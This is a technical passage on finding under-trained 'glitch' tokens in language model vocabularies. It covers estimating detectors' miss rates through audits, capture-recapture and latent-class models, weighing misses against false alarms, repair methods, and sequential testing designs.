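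Some general-purpose scanners test a fixed list of strings. garak, an open-source program that checks language models for many kinds of weakness, has two probes for faulty tokens. The full version tests about 140 strings, and the quick version tests 100 of them to save time. Both are off unless the user selects them, so an ordinary scan may not test for faulty tokens at all.

Most of the strings on this list, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd", come from the tokenizer that Rumbelow and Watkins studied in 2023. In a model with a different tokenizer, most of them are no longer single tokens, so the probe reveals little about that model's own faulty tokens. Even if every string on the list were a faulty token in Llama 3 8B, the full probe would cover only a quarter of the 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed there.

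### Tokens that the tools leave out

Before screening begins, Land and Bartolo and Wu and colleagues remove some types of token from the vocabulary.

Undecodable tokens contain only part of a character. Computers store many characters as two to four bytes, and a tokenizer that works on bytes may have a token for, say, the first two bytes of a Chinese character. That token can't be turned into text by itself, so a program can't paste it into a prompt as text. Wu and colleagues exclude these tokens because they do not correspond to any meaningful text from a user. This is true of each token alone, but a user who types a rare character or an emoji may send the model several of them in a row. Land and Bartolo found that many undecodable tokens appear under-trained, and list them separately without testing them in prompts. Tang and colleagues include these tokens in their three tasks.

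Unreachable tokens are in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer never produces them. To find them, a program turns each token into text and tokenizes the text again. If it gets a different result, the token is unreachable. Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 such tokens for emojis, all apparently untrained. Leaving unreachable tokens out of testing is safe as long as no input can produce them, but a software update can change this. Land and Bartolo at first classified tokens for HTML tags in Google's Gemma models as unreachable, and Google then released a fix. In OLMo, more than 200 tokens for spaces and line breaks seem to have occurred in training but are now unreachable, partly because of a change in the tokenizer software. A team should therefore repeat the check for unreachable tokens whenever it updates the tokenizer.

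The tools recognize special tokens, such as Jamba's start marker, by their form, usually a name in square or angle brackets. Excluding them from testing can hide many untrained tokens. Jamba v0.1, in which Land and Bartolo confirmed 6 faulty tokens, has 1,542 untrained special tokens. Whether this matters depends on whether the application removes special tokens from what users type. Some tokenizers accept them as ordinary input, and Land and Bartolo suspect that this is how supposedly unused special tokens ended up in some models' training data, through code and guides that mention them.

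A tool can also fail to test a token that is on its list. Tokenizers split text differently depending on what surrounds it, and tokens that start with a punctuation mark are especially sensitive to this. "$PostalCodesNL" becomes a different sequence of tokens when a space precedes it, and an opening quotation mark can merge with the first character of a token that begins with punctuation. The model then repeats the string correctly from other tokens, and the tool records a pass for a token the model never received. The tool can prevent this by tokenizing the finished prompt and checking that it contains the token being tested.

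## Estimating how many faulty tokens were missed

To calculate a detector's recall, researchers need a list of the faulty tokens. Zhang and colleagues made theirs by asking each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary and recording the ones it got wrong. This list omits any faulty token that the model can repeat, so missing such a token does not lower the detector's measured recall.

### Why published recall can be too high

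Suppose that 350 of the 500 faulty tokens in the example vocabulary fail the repetition prompt behind the key. The model repeats the other 150 correctly but misspells or misunderstands them. A detector flags 300 of the 500:

| | Detector flags | Detector clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty and in the key | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| Faulty but not in the key | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| All faulty tokens | 300 | 200 | 500 |

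The detector finds 280 of the 350 tokens in the key, so its measured recall is 80%. It actually finds 300 of the 500 faulty tokens, so its true recall is 60% and it misses 200 faulty tokens instead of 70. Scoring against the key also counts the 20 faulty tokens it finds outside the key as false alarms, which penalizes a detector for looking for more kinds of fault. GlitchProber would drop those 20, because it confirms each find with the same repetition test that produced the key. Its precision of 100% shows only that the test gives the same result twice. Li and colleagues likewise took the key for GlitchHunter from their own earlier prompt tests.

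Medical researchers call this kind of error verification bias. In its original form, doctors give the definitive examination mainly to patients with a positive first test, so the sick patients whom the first test missed never enter the count. (When the test under study is itself part of the reference, as with GlitchProber, the narrower term is incorporation bias.)

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues flagged 265,098 tokens on three tasks, and a key based on repetition alone would leave out 119,019 of them. A detector that found everything in the repetition key and nothing else would have a recall of 100% against that key, but 55% against the three-task key. The 55% figure varies by model, from 49% for Gemma-4-E4B to 63% for Llama-3.1-70B. It is probably too low, since some of the tokens that failed the length task must be normal tokens whose length the model miscounted. Without the length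 task, recall over the ten models would be 70%.

A key that lists too many tokens can also make recall look too low. As a baseline for GlitchHunter, Li and colleagues drew a random half of each vocabulary, which should have a recall of about 50%. They report about 39%, with little variation between models. They averaged over 100 draws, so chance can't explain the gap. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the random half contained 898 faulty tokens on average, which implies about 1,800 in the whole vocabulary, but the recall figures imply a key of about 2,300. If 1,800 is right, GlitchHunter found 83% of the faulty tokens, not the published 65%.

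### Auditing the cleared tokens

The most direct way to estimate how many faulty tokens a tool missed is to draw a random sample of the tokens it passed and test them far more thoroughly. Rerunning the original prompts will mostly reproduce the original results, so the new tests should include tasks that the tool left out, such as questions about meaning, and a person should read the answers.

The arithmetic is the same as for a token that fails only now and then, with audited tokens in place of runs. If the audit recognizes every faulty token it examines and finds none in a sample of n, the 95% upper limit on f, the share of cleared tokens that are faulty, is

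f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if an audit of 1,000 cleared tokens finds no faults, the upper limit on the share of cleared tokens that are faulty is about 0.3%. That still allows about 300 misses in 100,000 cleared tokens.

A single test of the example vocabulary clears 94,625 tokens, of which 100 are faulty. A sample of 1,000 cleared tokens would contain about one faulty token on average, with a 35% chance of containing none. To bring the upper limit down to 10 misses, the team would have to audit about 24,500 cleared tokens, a quarter of the total, and find no faulty ones. If the team found three faulty tokens in a sample of 1,000, the best estimate would be 284 misses, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 830.

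In Land and Bartolo's full run on OLMo, 16 of the 48,582 tokens below their 2% screening cutoff failed the prompts. A random audit of 1,000 of these tokens would have had a 72% chance of finding none of the 16. In that case, the team would have reported an upper limit of about 145 misses, nine times the true number.

A team can sample more heavily where it expects misses, as long as it scales up the results from each group separately. Suppose it audits 800 of the 2,000 tokens just below a screening cutoff and 200 of the remaining 96,000. This gives a good estimate for the first group, but even if none of the 200 tokens is faulty, the second group could still contain more than 1,400 misses.

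The upper limit also covers only faults that the audit can detect. If the audit catches 60% of the faulty tokens it examines, the limit after 1,000 clean results rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. The audit may well catch a smaller share of faulty tokens than the same prompts would across the whole vocabulary, because the faulty tokens that passed the first tests are mostly mild cases. The team can measure this share by adding known faulty tokens, preferably mild ones, to the sample without telling the person who reads the answers.

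Tang and colleagues have already retested some cleared tokens to find the most reliable pieces for splitting a faulty token into normal ones. All the candidate pieces had passed the same three tests, so the researchers ran three more prompts on each and recorded the share it failed. They do not publish these shares, and the candidates are not a random sample, since each is a piece of a faulty string. An audit could start by running the three additional prompts on a random sample of cleared tokens, which would take little compute.

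### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works with two detectors. If detector A finds n₁ faulty tokens, detector B finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose detector A finds 400 faulty tokens, detector B finds 300, and 240 are on both lists. B has found 60% of A's tokens. If B also finds 60% of all faulty tokens, the total is 300 / 0.6 = 500. The two lists together contain 460 different tokens, so neither detector found the other 40. Allowing for chance, the 95% interval for the total is about 482 to 518.

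If both detectors flag 270 of the same tokens, the estimated total drops to 444. The two lists now contain 430 different tokens, so the estimated number missed is about 14. If the vocabulary has 500 faulty tokens, the detectors have missed 70. The 95% interval, about 435 to 454, is narrower than before and does not contain 500.

This happens when both detectors find the same easy tokens. In the next table, half of the 500 faulty tokens are severe and half are mild.

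| Faulty tokens | A finds | B finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 severe | 250 | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| 250 mild | 150 | 75 | 45 | 70 |
| All 500 | 400 | 300 | 270 | 70 |

Within each row, the detectors are independent. For example, B finds 30% of all mild tokens and 30% of the mild tokens on A's list. But most of the tokens on A's list are severe, and B finds 90% of those. B therefore finds 67.5% of A's list but only 60% of all faulty tokens. The formula uses the higher figure as B's recall.

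The formula gives 250 for each row when applied to the rows separately, which adds up to the correct total of 500. A team can't directly see which tokens are severe, but it can group tokens by an observable property, such as script or embedding length, and add up the estimates for each group. This removes the bias only to the extent that the groups separate tokens that are easy to detect from those that are hard to detect.

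OLMo shows how badly capture-recapture can underestimate the total when detectors are similar. Land and Bartolo tried several embedding rankings on this model. One led to 175 confirmed tokens and another to 179, while the full run confirmed 191. They do not publish the overlap between the two lists, but they describe the rankings as highly correlated. If the lists shared 174 tokens, they would contain 180 different ones. Capture-recapture would also estimate a total of 180, so the estimated number of missed tokens would be zero instead of 11.

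False alarms, by contrast, usually make the estimate too high. If each detector in the first example also listed 50 normal tokens that the other did not, the formula would give 656 faulty tokens instead of 500, and 96 missed instead of 40. A team should therefore confirm that the listed tokens are faulty before counting them. The estimate is also too high when the detectors specialize in different kinds of fault, because they then share few tokens.

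The total estimated from the overlap between two repetition detectors covers only faults that at least one of them has some chance of finding, so it leaves out tokens that the model repeats correctly but misunderstands.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Latent-class models treat each token's true state as unknown and estimate it from the pattern of test results. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a well-known version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, for cases where several doctors question the same patient and record different answers. The method starts with a rough guess at which tokens are faulty, uses it to estimate the base rate and each test's error rates, and then calculates each token's probability of being faulty from those estimates. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

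Let xᵢ be 1 if a token fails test i and 0 if it passes. With base rate π, the model assumes that a pattern of three results occurs with probability

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = π · ∏ pᵢ^xᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − xᵢ) + (1 − π) · ∏ qᵢ^xᵢ (1 − qᵢ)^(1 − xᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that a faulty and a normal token fail test i. There are seven unknowns. Three tests have eight possible patterns, and since their shares must add up to 1, seven of them are free to vary, which is just enough.

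Applying two tests to one set of tokens yields three independent proportions, too few to estimate five unknowns (the share of tokens that are faulty, and each test's false positive and false negative rates). Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by applying both tests to two populations with different base rates, which yields six proportions for six unknowns. A token tester could use the tokens with the shortest embeddings as one population and all other tokens as the second. But the method requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations, and faulty tokens with short embeddings are probably easier to catch.

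In the example vocabulary with three independent tests, the model would recover the true figures. It would give a token a 95% probability of being faulty if it failed all three tests, 21% if it failed two, and 0.4% if it failed one. Summing these probabilities over the tokens that a rule clears gives the expected number of misses, which is 52 for the two-of-three rule.

The model assumes that there are exactly two kinds of token, that faulty ones fail more often than normal ones, and that the tests are independent within each kind. The last assumption does not hold if some faulty tokens have milder faults than others, or if some normal tokens are harder to copy. The table shows the model's estimates for the 100,000 tokens in three cases. In the second, half of the faulty tokens fail 95% of tests and half fail 65%. In the third, one in ten normal tokens fails 32% of tests and the rest fail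 2%.

| Case | True number faulty | Model's estimate | True average sensitivity | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 500 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Severe and mild faults | 500 | 448 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Some difficult normal tokens | 500 | 6,693 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the third case, the model has classified many of the difficult normal tokens as faulty because they tend to fail several tests at once. The model fits the test results perfectly in all three cases, so the results alone can't show whether it is wrong. Adding a fourth test gives 15 independent proportions for estimating nine unknowns. This makes it possible to detect a bad fit, but a wrong model may still fit well.

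Checking a small number of tokens by hand can expose the error. In the third case, the model gives tokens that failed two of the three tests a 92% probability of being faulty, but only 8% of them are. Carefully examining 20 of them would reveal the mistake.

Tang and colleagues ran three tests on every token of ten vocabularies, so they have the results needed to fit such a model. However, they publish only how many tokens failed the first test, at least one of the first two, and at least one of the three. Fitting the model would require the number of tokens with each of the eight possible combinations of passing and failing the three tests.

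### Counting tokens in the training data

How often a token occurs in the training data does not depend on any prompt or answer. Most developers keep their data private, but Land and Bartolo obtained the counts for OLMo v1.7 from its developers. They compared each token's embedding with its count in the first pass through the training data and found a strong correlation across ten orders of magnitude.

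This confirms that the embedding rankings pick out tokens that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. It does not give a miss rate for the prompts, because Land and Bartolo compare the embeddings with both the counts and the prompt results, but do not compare the counts with the prompt results.

A substitute for the original data can also help. The LessWrong post *glitch token catalog almost a full clear* tokenized all of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, recorded which tokens occurred at least once, and looked up the rare ones in context. This revealed the source of all but two of the GPT-2 glitch tokens that an earlier post had left unexplained. Tokenizing the text first matters because a plain search for " TheNitrome" would also count every " TheNitromeFan".

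A rare token isn't necessarily faulty. Of the 993 OLMo tokens that looked least trained, 818 passed Land and Bartolo's prompts. Some of these are probably misses, since the prompts are lenient. Others may work normally, because a model may learn a distinctive string from a few clear examples and can copy a token without knowing much about it. A team that treated every rare token as faulty would count all 818 as misses without evidence that any of them is faulty.

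Common tokens can also fail tests. Li and colleagues found that the tokens they had flagged made up between 2.1% and 3.4% of the text in three collections of chat and instruction data, on average over seven models. At that rate, nearly every paragraph of a chat would go wrong if all flagged tokens caused trouble in ordinary use. Many of them are probably tokens that the model uses well but can't spell or measure. Vicuna-13B, for example, spelled "doesn" (from "doesn't") as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n". A key based on training counts would list such a token as normal, although it is faulty under a definition that includes spelling.

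Training counts are most informative when they are zero. A model has had no chance to learn the meaning or spelling of a token that never occurred at any stage of training, so a tester can treat the token as faulty in those respects without running a prompt. The share of these tokens that pass the automated test is a miss rate free of verification bias, though it covers only the most severe faults. If 10% of them passed, the miss rate for all faulty tokens would probably be higher, because milder faults are easier to miss.

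## Weighing a missed token against a false alarm

A rule that catches more faulty tokens will usually flag more normal tokens too, so a team can't decide whether to change its rule just by estimating how many faulty tokens the tool missed. The team also has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss.

### The expected loss

The cost of a search has three parts:

loss = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm + prompts × cost of a prompt

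Only the ratios between these losses affect the choice of rule, so the next table gives every loss as an equivalent number of false alarms. It covers three independent tests on each token of the example vocabulary. It leaves out the prompts because every rule uses the same 300,000.

| One miss costs as much as | Any-failure rule | Two of three | All-failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 14,195 | 773 | 256 |
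| 10 false alarms | 14,231 | 1,241 | 2,452 |
| 100 false alarms | 14,591 | 5,921 | 24,412 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 18,191 | 52,721 | 244,012 |

For example, the two-of-three rule has 52 misses and 721 false alarms, so if a miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, its loss is 52 × 10 + 721 = 1,241.

Moving from the all-failure rule to two-of-three adds the tokens that fail exactly two tests. This avoids 192 misses and adds 709 false alarms, so it pays if a miss costs more than

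(721 − 12) / (244 − 52) = 3.7 false alarms

Moving from two-of-three to the any-failure rule adds the tokens that fail exactly one test, which pays only if a miss costs more than

(14,191 − 721) / (52 − 4) = 281 false alarms

The two-of-three rule is therefore best when one miss is as bad as between about 4 and about 281 false alarms. Below that range the all-failure rule is best, and above it the any-failure rule is. A team that compared only those two would switch between them at 59 false alarms per miss, where the weighted total of misses and false alarms for either rule is almost four times that for two-of-three.

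The number of prompts matters if the tool runs the tests in series. Two-of-three then needs about 210,000 prompts, compared with 106,000 for the all-failure rule and 284,000 for the any-failure rule. If a prompt counts as a hundredth of a false alarm, two-of-three has the lowest weighted total of misses, false alarms and prompts when a miss counts as between 9 and 296 false alarms.

The range also depends on the tokens. If test results for faulty tokens have a correlation of 0.3, and one in ten normal tokens fails 32% of tests while the rest fail 2%, the range narrows to between about 20 and 168. Screening changes it even more, so a rule that suits a whole vocabulary can be far too strict for a screened list. Of the 2,000 tokens picked in the earlier screening example, only 1,550 are normal, so the any-failure rule becomes the best choice once a miss is about 5 times as bad as a false alarm.

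### What a miss costs

The formula weights every miss equally, but a missed token does harm only when it appears in the input and the answer depends on it.

This could happen often, judging by Li and colleagues' counts of flagged tokens in chat data. In the larger version of ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, an average of about 2% of tokens were flagged, ranging from 0.94% for Text-Davinci-003 to 3.87% for Vicuna-13B.

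Their broad definition inflates these figures, and the results for two OpenAI models also look odd. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer, so Li and colleagues counted the same tokens for both, but they flagged 1.23% for GPT-3.5 and 2.62% for GPT-4. GPT-4 is the stronger model and is unlikely to have had twice as much trouble with ordinary conversations. A few very common tokens on its list could account for the difference.

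A newer count by Tang and colleagues is much lower. On average over ten models, only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained a flagged token. If 2% of all tokens were faulty, a question of 100 tokens would contain at least one faulty token 87% of the time. The benchmarks differ from ShareGPT in content, but Tang and colleagues also flag any token that fails one of three tasks, so a narrower definition doesn't explain the gap.

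A flagged token seldom changed the result. Tang and colleagues had replacements for the flagged tokens in 489 of these questions, and using them changed seven outcomes, correcting five wrong answers and making two right answers wrong. But in their tasks built around the token, such as copying a sentence that contained it, most of the sampled tokens caused at least one failure. A miss may therefore matter very little in a maths problem and a great deal in a program that has to return names unchanged. Programming questions were also the most likely to contain a flagged token (7.6%, compared with 0.6% of school maths problems).

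Faulty tokens can also waste computing time. Li and colleagues found that answers averaged 199 tokens when prompts contained flagged tokens, compared with 59 when they contained normal ones. Tang and colleagues report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that faulty tokens can lead models to produce unsafe outputs.

### What a false alarm costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the team does with the list of flagged tokens. If a person spends a minute checking each one, the false alarms take 12 hours to check under the two-of-three rule and about 237 hours under the any-failure rule.

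Removing a normal token from a finished model can do lasting damage. The tokenizer then has to split that token's text into shorter tokens, a sequence the model may rarely have seen in training. In *The Vocabulary Tax*, Singkul (2026) trimmed the vocabularies of six small models to save memory and measured the effect in bits per character, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In five of the models, it rose by about 2.5% for each 1% of a text's original tokens that the trimmed tokenizer no longer reproduced.

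The harm from removing tokens depends more on how common they are than on how many are removed. When Singkul's method predicted that less than 1% of new text would be split differently, removing a median of 90% of the vocabulary raised bits per character by at most 2%. In the worst case, where the method had flagged its sample of English text as too small, bits per character rose by 23%.

If the normal tokens that each rule flags were as common as the average normal token, the two-of-three rule's 721 would make up about 0.7% of a text, and removing them would raise bits per character by about 1.8%. The any-failure rule's 14,191 would make up 14%, and removing them would raise bits per character by more than a third at the same rate, although Singkul's results don't cover such a large share. Normal tokens that fail tests are probably rarer than average, which would make these estimates too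 high.

Removing a token can also break longer tokens that the tokenizer builds from it. Singkul found that the usual way of trimming left a median of 828 tokens per vocabulary that the tokenizer could no longer produce. Keeping the shorter tokens they are built from solved the problem but made the vocabulary about 6% larger.

Tang and colleagues had the same problem when they deleted the merge rules that produce flagged tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed about 8,100 flagged tokens but broke about 10,300 normal ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, it fixed about 12,000 and broke about 14,200. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure". Careless removal can do more harm than good even when the flagged token really is faulty.

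The effect also depends on the task. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) reports that models could lose more than 62.5% of their vocabulary without doing worse on tasks such as classification, but that translation was more sensitive to the loss.

Retraining can damage the whole model. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, fine-tuned five models on flagged tokens paired with the correct answers. Their average score fell from 31.4% to 25.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 50.8% to 49.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They did not test how the damage varies with the number of normal tokens flagged by mistake, so we can't tell from these results how much damage each false alarm does.

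Editing a single token is more precise. GlitchEdit, the repair method from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, mixes the token's embedding with those of similar normal tokens. If the token was normal, this could degrade an embedding that already worked. In the ten models that Tang and colleagues tested for *GlitchPatch*, only 182 of 1.58 million normal tokens stopped passing the three tasks after GlitchEdit. That count leaves out normal tokens flagged by mistake, because the researchers treat every flagged token as faulty.

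### What a repair can recover

A repair reaches only the tokens on the list, so a missed token stays broken however good the repair is.

GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component to the model, which switches on only when the input contains a listed token. This avoids most of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, with average scores of 31.0% on GSM8K and 51.1% on MMLU. Fan and colleagues report that, after the repair, five models correctly repeated an average of 86.88% of their flagged tokens, from 69% for Gemma-2b-it to 95% for Mistral-7B. They measured this with the same repetition prompt they had used to find the tokens and train the component, so the result doesn't show whether the models can now use the tokens in other ways.

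Tang and colleagues tested several repair methods on ten mostly newer models and counted a token as repaired only if it passed all three tests: repetition, spelling and length.

| Repair method | Repair rate in its developers' first test | Repair rate in *GlitchPatch* |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 50.06% | 24.63% |
| GlitchCleaner | 86.88% | 70.73% |
| GlitchEdit | not a repair rate (see below) | 58.39% |
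| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 85.10% |

The 50.06% for GlitchProber comes from Zhang and colleagues. The lower rates in the last column probably reflect both the harder criterion and the different models. Tang and colleagues developed GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch themselves, so the comparison is not independent.

GlitchEdit's main published result is a fall in the average share of unsafe outputs from 96.36% to 2.87% across the models tested. This doesn't show whether a model can repeat or understand the token after the edit, since a safe answer can still be wrong. The unsafe share fell from 23.4% to 8.8% in *GlitchPatch* when flagged tokens were drawn at random. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on which tokens and prompts the researchers choose.

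In the example vocabulary, the two-of-three rule finds 448 of the 500 faulty tokens. A repair that works on 86.88% of those would fix about 389 and leave about 111 broken, including the 52 that the rule missed. Under the all-failure rule, the same repair would fix only about 222, and even a perfect repair would leave 244 broken because the rule misses them.

If repairs sometimes fail, a miss matters a little less, because flagging the token might not have helped. At a repair rate of 86.88%, two-of-three is the best rule when one miss is weighted as heavily as 4.2 to 323 false alarms, compared with 3.7 to 281 if repairs always work. This assumes that a failed repair does no harm.

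### Cleaning, filtering and counting

A false alarm does fairly little harm when a team is cleaning a vocabulary before training a new model. The model can learn the string from shorter tokens, and the team can give the free place to another token. *Pruned BPE* (2026) describes a method that removes rarely used tokens from the vocabulary the model sees and fills their places with more common ones. The removed tokens stay inside the tokenizer so that longer tokens can still form. A miss may cause trouble in every model that uses the vocabulary. This difference in harm favours the two-of-three rule, or even the any-failure rule if the team keeps flagged tokens that are common in the new training text.

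The prompt results have to come from an older model with the same vocabulary. A token that was faulty in that model may work in the new one if the new training text contains it often enough. Removing tokens without replacing them may not help. According to *Pruned BPE*, earlier experiments with this kind of trimming found no consistent improvement and possible harm.

For a filter on a deployed model, the best rule depends on what happens to a message that contains a flagged token. If the 14,191 normal tokens flagged by the any-failure rule make up 1% of what users type, and each message is 100 tokens long, a filter that rejects every message with a flagged token would reject 63% of harmless messages. If the normal tokens flagged by the other rules are just as common on average, the filter would reject about 5% under two-of-three and 0.1% under the all-failure rule. Few services could accept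 even 5%, so such a filter needs a rule that flags very few normal tokens.

A filter can split a flagged token into shorter ones and let the message through, as GlitchPatch does. Splitting increased the average response time by less than 0.1%. GlitchPatch accepts a split only if the model passes several tests with it, which limits the harm from flagging a normal token. A filter like this can therefore use a looser rule for flagging tokens.

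The loss formula suits accidental failures better than deliberate attacks. An attacker may need only one missed token, so reducing the misses from 52 to 4 could make little difference to security.

Researchers who count faults for a paper face a different problem, because misses lower the count and false alarms raise it. In the example vocabulary, the any-failure rule flags 14,687 tokens, two-of-three flags 1,169 and the all-failure rule flags 268. The last figure is the closest to the true 500, although the rule misses almost half of the faulty tokens. If the researchers know the rule's sensitivity s and false-alarm rate a, they can correct the count:

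estimated number faulty = (number flagged − 100,000 × a) / (s − a)

For two-of-three, this gives (1,169 − 725) / (0.896 − 0.00725) = 500. But if the researchers put the false-alarm rate at 0.6% instead of 0.725%, the estimate rises to 640. The all-failure count is less sensitive to this error because it contains only about 12 false alarms. It works well as a minimum, as long as the researchers don't present it as the total.

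Testers can also publish how many tokens failed no tests, one test, two tests and so on. In the example, 85,313 tokens fail none, 13,518 fail one, 901 fail two and 268 fail all three. Readers can then see how many tokens they would flag by requiring one, two or three failures, and choose based on how much harm a missed token or a false alarm would do in their own work.

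## Spending more tests on doubtful tokens

After three tests on every token in the example vocabulary, 85,313 tokens have passed all three, and only 4 of them are faulty. The other 14,687 have failed at least once, including the remaining 496 faulty tokens. A fourth test on the whole vocabulary would use most of its prompts on tokens that are hardly in doubt, so a team with prompts to spare should use them on the tokens that have failed.

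### A second round for tokens that failed

A two-stage design clears every token that passes all three tests in stage one. In stage two, it runs five new tests on each of the other 14,687 tokens and flags those that fail at least two of the five.

A faulty token fails fewer than two of five tests with probability 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0067. Stage two therefore misses about 3 faulty tokens, on top of the 4 that stage one missed. A normal token fails two or more with probability 0.0226, so 321 of the 14,191 normal tokens in stage two become false alarms.

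| Design | Misses | False alarms | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three, every token | 52 | 721 | 300,000 |
| Two of four, every token | 14 | 1,395 | 400,000 |
| Two stages | 7 | 321 | 373,000 |

The two-stage design uses about 24% more prompts than the flat two-of-three rule and makes fewer errors of both kinds. It also does better than running a fourth test on every token, which uses even more prompts. If the tool stops testing a token as soon as the verdict can't change, the flat rule needs about 210,000 prompts and the two-stage design about 345,000, which is 64% more.

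These figures assume independent tests. If the results for faulty tokens have a correlation of 0.3, the two-stage design misses 49 tokens and the flat rule misses 82. The second stage then cuts misses by 41%, compared with 86% when the tests are independent.

Normal tokens that are hard to copy cause a worse problem. Suppose again that one normal token in ten fails 32% of tests and the rest fail 2%. The two-stage design now raises 3,516 false alarms, more than the flat rule's 2,511, because most of the hard-to-copy tokens reach stage two and about half of those fail at least two of the five new tests. Requiring three failures in stage two reduces false alarms to about 1,300. With the same correlation of 0.3, this stricter version misses 82 faulty tokens, as many as the flat rule, so its only remaining advantage is that it raises about half as many false alarms.

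The five new prompts should differ from the first three as much as possible. Otherwise a detail such as a dropped leading space could make a normal token fail both stages.

### A running score for each token

In stage two, the two-stage design treats a token that failed all three stage-one tests the same as one that failed a single test. The sequential probability ratio test instead keeps all the results in a running score and stops when the score reaches one of two limits. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) set out this test for uses such as factory quality control.

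Each result changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is for a faulty token than for a normal one:

fail: ln(p/q) = ln(0.8/0.05) = +2.77

pass: ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = ln(0.2/0.95) = −1.56

The limits depend on the error rates that the team will accept. With a target of a = 0.001 for false alarms and b = 0.01 for misses, they are

flag at or above ln((1 − b)/a) = ln(0.99/0.001) = +6.90

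clear at or below ln(b/(1 − a)) = ln(0.01/0.999) = −4.60

Every token starts at 0, and the tool keeps testing while the score lies between the limits.

| Results | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| three passes | −4.67 | clear |
| three failures | +8.32 | flag |
| one failure, then four passes | −3.46 | test again |
| one failure, then five passes | −5.02 | clear |
| one pass, then three failures | +6.76 | test again |

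About 86% of normal tokens pass their first three tests and need no more. To estimate the average number of tests, divide the average final score by the average change per test. For a normal token, the average change is 0.05 × 2.77 − 0.95 × 1.56 = −1.34, and

expected tests ≈ ((1 − a) × (−4.60) + a × 6.90) / (−1.34) = 3.4

This approximation assumes that the score stops exactly on a limit. In practice the last result usually pushes it past the limit, so the exact average is slightly higher, at 3.5 tests for a normal token and 4.4 for a faulty one. The overshoot also makes errors rarer than the targets allow. In the example vocabulary, this method needs about 353,000 prompts and produces 4 misses and 21 false alarms. Giving every token the same number of tests would take nine per token, or 900,000 prompts, to meet the same targets.

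No other method with the same error rates needs fewer prompts on average, for either faulty or normal tokens. But that result assumes the tests are independent and that faulty and normal tokens fail with the probabilities the tool uses. A faulty token that fails only half of its tests has a 23% chance of being cleared, when the target is 1%. If the correlation between tests is 0.3, the method misses about 46 of the 500 faulty tokens, only slightly fewer than the two-stage design. If one normal token in ten is difficult, the method raises about 2,600 false alarms, slightly more than the flat rule.

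The order of the prompts also matters. Most tokens get no more than three tests, so if the first three prompts all ask for repetition and the fourth asks for spelling, the tool will clear nearly every token that the model can copy but not spell. The first three prompts should therefore cover different tasks.

### A list of suspects

Some tokens stay between the limits for a long time. If a token fails about 36% of its tests, its score does not change on average, so the tool needs a maximum number of tests and a label for tokens that reach that maximum.

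*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tests AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent passes or fails only if the evidence is strong enough, and otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". For example, suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, it does not pass, because the 95% interval for its true success rate extends below 85%. With the same 90% success rate over 200 runs, it passes.

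If the sequential test stops after ten tests per token, the example vocabulary divides as follows:

| Verdict | Faulty tokens | Normal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| flagged | 489 | 21 |
| suspect | 7 | 537 |
| cleared | 4 | 98,942 |

A team that only rewrites flagged strings could treat the suspects as faulty too and accept 537 more false alarms, while a team that removes tokens from the vocabulary could keep them. The list of suspects stops being useful if it grows too long for anyone to act on. Under the flat two-of-three rule, it would contain the 13,518 tokens that fail exactly one test, only 48 of which are faulty.

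A suspect list can also hide misses. If developers leave suspects out of the recall calculation, a tool can score higher by listing difficult tokens as suspects instead of clearing or flagging them. Developers should therefore report recall twice, once with suspects counted as cleared and once with them counted as flagged.

### Savings measured on language models

Several 2026 studies measure how much adaptive testing saves, though none looks for faulty tokens. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used stored results for 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping once a model's score was accurate to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the test questions. They also compared pairs of models and stopped when one was clearly better. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the questions, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart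 typically needed all of them.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that close comparisons may require almost the full set. Most normal tokens are easy to tell from severely faulty ones, so fewer tests may be enough to separate them. Mildly faulty tokens are harder to tell from normal ones and may need nearly all the tests.

One of Arviv and colleagues' experiments is more like token testing, because it sorts models into groups. The program stopped testing a model once its score was clearly below 60 points, and measured the others to within 2 points. It used 30% of the questions, compared with 50% when it measured every model that precisely. They caution that the stopping point depends on the results so far, so a second run may stop at a different point unless the tester controls the randomness. A token tester should record the order of the prompts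 for the same reason.

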